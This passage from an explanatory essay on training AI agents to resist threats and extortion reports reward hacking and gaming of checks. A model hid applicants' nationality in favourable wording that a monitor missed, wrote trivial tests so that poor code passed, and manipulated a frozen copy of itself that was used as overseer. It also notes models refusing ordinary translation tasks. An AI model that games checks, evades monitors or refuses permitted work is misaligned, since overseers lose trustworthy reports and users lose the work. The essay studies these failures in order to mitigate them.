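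(immediate reward) + (overseer's approval),

and gets no credit for rewards at later steps. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, so all the foresight that training rewards comes from the overseer. This builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. The experimenters rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality by describing the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for another, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. Models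 trained with MONA scored lower but didn't use nationality.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, which gave poor code a high score. The MONA models scored lower on their own tests and higher on tests they hadn't seen. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the test-writing step got credit for the reward at the code-writing step.

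Unlike COALA-PG, MONA could credit a refusal without also reinforcing everything else that raises later reward. MONA reinforces an agent for influencing others only in ways the overseer endorses, so the overseer can approve of refusing threats while disapproving of making them.

The overseer's forecast can be rough. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in a gridworld where the agent could push a block in front of a camera and then score twice. The agent could still learn the intended behaviour, although with more noise it needed credit for rewards a few steps ahead. In the running example, the agent refuses as long as the estimated cost of an extra concession is above 50. The true figure is 200 at p = 0.5, so the overseer could underestimate it by a factor of nearly four without changing the agent's choice. At p = 1, where the true figure is about 89, an underestimate of 44%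 would make the agent concede.

How the overseer makes the forecast matters more. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation. They had a frozen copy of the model finish the episode and used the result as the approval. The reward hacking returned because the model learned to influence the frozen copy. The same shortcut would remove the credit for deterrence, since a simulation that stops at the end of the episode would include only the extra 50 lost by refusing.

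Farquhar and colleagues expect the overseer to often predict the value of an action directly. The overseer could also consult a prediction market or commission a research team, since training doesn't require a quick answer. The team could run the experiments described earlier, with groups of threateners, and give the overseer the resulting threat rates.

None of the MONA experiments involved threats. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as a chatbot flattering a user who scores each reply. An agent could similarly win approval for a concession by describing the threat as a reasonable business proposal. Farquhar and colleagues note that this kind of hacking can become more likely if the agent explains its action before the overseer scores it.

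"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, because it gives up effective strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. That loss might be smaller if a developer used MONA only for messages that contain demands. But the agent would then face two scoring rules, and whoever decides which rule applies would still have to distinguish offers from threats.

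An overseer has an advantage over a fixed penalty in unclear cases, because they can apply the earlier test of whether the company would want a reputation for accepting this kind of proposal. Accepting a renewal deadline passes that test, and so does heeding an honest warning.

### Reputation as a reward

Researchers who train groups of agents have used reputation in a similar way. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed agents on a grid, where each plays games such as the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. After each round, the neighbours rate the agent, and its reputation is a running average of these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent then learns from

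β × payoff + (1 − β) × reputation × payoff,

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff, and one with a reputation of 0 keeps half. An action that damages the agent's reputation therefore costs it something immediately, even if the neighbours would take many rounds to respond.

In LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), a method by Ren and colleagues, each agent also learns how to rate its neighbours, rather than following rules written in advance. It learns which ratings lead them to behave in ways that raise its own reward. Ren and colleagues found that LR2 promotes cooperation and makes it more stable in several games. However, when neighbours rated the same agent differently, cooperation sometimes improved and sometimes suffered.

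The formula would favor conceding in the running example because the payoffs there are losses. With β at 0.5, an agent that refuses and has a perfect reputation scores −150. One that concedes and has a reputation of 0 scores −50, because the bad reputation halves its loss. A designer could fix this by adding a constant to every payoff. With 250 added, refusing scores 100 and conceding scores 75, assuming a single answer decides the reputation. But with 200 added the two answers tie, and with less than 200 conceding scores higher. The constant plays the same role as the penalty k, and the designer has to choose it.

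The ratings also have to favour refusing. A rule that gives good ratings for cooperation might count giving in as cooperation. Ren and colleagues describe a better-suited rule, Stern Judging, which gives a good rating to agents that cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Under that rule, refusing a known extortionist would improve an agent's reputation.

LR2 lets every neighbour rate an agent, so a threatener could be one of the raters. Since each agent learns a rating rule that furthers its own interests, the threatener might learn to give bad ratings to agents that refuse its threats. It could then threaten agents with bad ratings, like a customer who demands a refund in return for not posting a bad review.

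Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that rewarding reputation assumes in advance the norm that a higher reputation is desirable. They add that the balance between reputation and ordinary reward needs careful tuning. Their method, COOPER, uses only the rewards from the game. Agents combine gossip from neighbours with their own experience to judge one another, and learn which judgements help them earn more. Song and colleagues report that cooperation and shared norms emerged together when the agents played copies of themselves.

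With COOPER, the designer doesn't have to guess how much reputation is worth, because the agents experience the consequences of their reputations. The experiments used ten agents and 50-step episodes. All reputations reset to zero at the start of each episode, so a refusal could earn credit only if other agents reacted to it before the reset.

### Deflecting the threat

Sometimes the harm from refusing is so large that the agent should give in. If a carried-out threat reduced reward by 10,000 instead of 150, and conceding still reduced it by 100, refusing would be better only if it prevented more than 99% of threats. At the threat rates in the running example, an agent that always refused would lose 1,000 per episode, compared with 90 for one that always conceded.

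A penalty of 200 per concession produces this behaviour without any special rule, because conceding then counts as a loss of 300, far less than 10,000. But the agent refuses only threats of harm up to 300, so a threatener can succeed by threatening something worse. An absolute rule against conceding would remove the incentive to make worse threats, but would leave the agent exposed to threateners who make threats regardless of its policy.

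Surrogate goals can reduce the harm from threats without changing how often the agent gives in. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares such a goal to a "honeypot", a decoy that attracts attacks. In its example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertisements against Bob. Bob could make his agent care as much about preventing her from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

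With the original costs of 100 and 150, the benefit depends on how often the agent refuses.

| Concession probability | Loss per episode, ordinary threats | Loss per episode if all threats move to the surrogate goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0 | 15 | 0 |
| p = 0.5 | 62.5 | 25 |
| p = 1 | 90 | 90 |

If training has already taught the agent to concede every time, the surrogate goal doesn't reduce its losses, because threateners never carry out their threats. It helps most when threats are catastrophic and the agent occasionally refuses. With a harm of 10,000 and an agent that concedes 90% of the time, threateners carry out a threat in about 8% of episodes, for an average loss of 820 per episode. Moving every threat to the surrogate goal would eliminate this loss, leaving only the average loss of 74 per episode from concessions.

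Reinforcement learning could also undo a surrogate goal. If the reward measures only Bob's real losses, he loses nothing when the agent refuses a threat to burn money and 100 when it concedes, so the agent learns to refuse. Alice would then go back to threatening advertisements. To keep the agent's responses the same, the reward has to count burned money as a loss of 150 even though Bob doesn't mind it.

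Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In each case the model chose whether to give in, and they sampled 20 answers per scenario. They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
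- Fine-tuning (further training on example answers) taught GPT-3.5 to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to the ordinary threat.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The three-step method keeps the prompts separate so that the model doesn't know, when it answers, that the real threat was only to burn money. A model that knew this might be less likely to give in.

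Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The ranking was the same for all the models tested, although GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than using answers from the more capable GPT-4.

Oesterheld and colleagues also checked whether the methods affected behaviour in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because an agent that cared about burned money might waste effort preventing it. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when it didn't, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple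 prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on tests of general ability, mostly because it refused to answer more often. The other methods had little or no effect on those tests.

The models were from 2023 and 2024, and the threats were written scenarios with two possible answers. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to change the prompts to get more varied behaviour, so the results don't show how these models would respond to threats by default.

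Surrogate goals also have hard cases. If the three-step method mistakes an honest offer for a threat to burn money, the mistake does little harm, since the model would only respond to a garbled version of the offer. A warning that a fire will destroy someone's cash should get a normal response, and Oesterheld and colleagues included some scenarios of that kind to test for confusion. A disguised threat may never reach the translation step.

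The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes a related idea for the worst cases. Two agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Both ideas require the other side to trust the agent to keep its word. An agent that expects less harm from conflict may also make more aggressive demands, which gives the other side a reason not to take part. Surrogate goals might also work only if the agent adopts them before making other commitments.

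### Where the estimate comes from

A developer can't tell from the training rewards whether the penalty for conceding was right. With the penalty k set to 60, an agent learns to refuse every threat whether refusing prevents eight-ninths of threats or none of them. Developers usually fix the number of threats in the training tasks, so the agent's answers don't change it. Once the agent stops conceding, it no longer incurs the penalty, and its scores look the same whether or not refusing deters threats. If refusing deters nobody, the agent will lose more after release than it would have by conceding.

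The designer therefore has to supply the estimate of deterrence that the agent didn't learn in training, as a penalty, an overseer's forecast or a weight on reputation. Surrogate goals depend less on this estimate because they don't change how the agent responds to threats, but this also means that an agent that concedes will keep conceding. The estimate can be rough, because the designer mainly needs to know whether refusing would prevent more than a third of threats, the break-even point in the running example.
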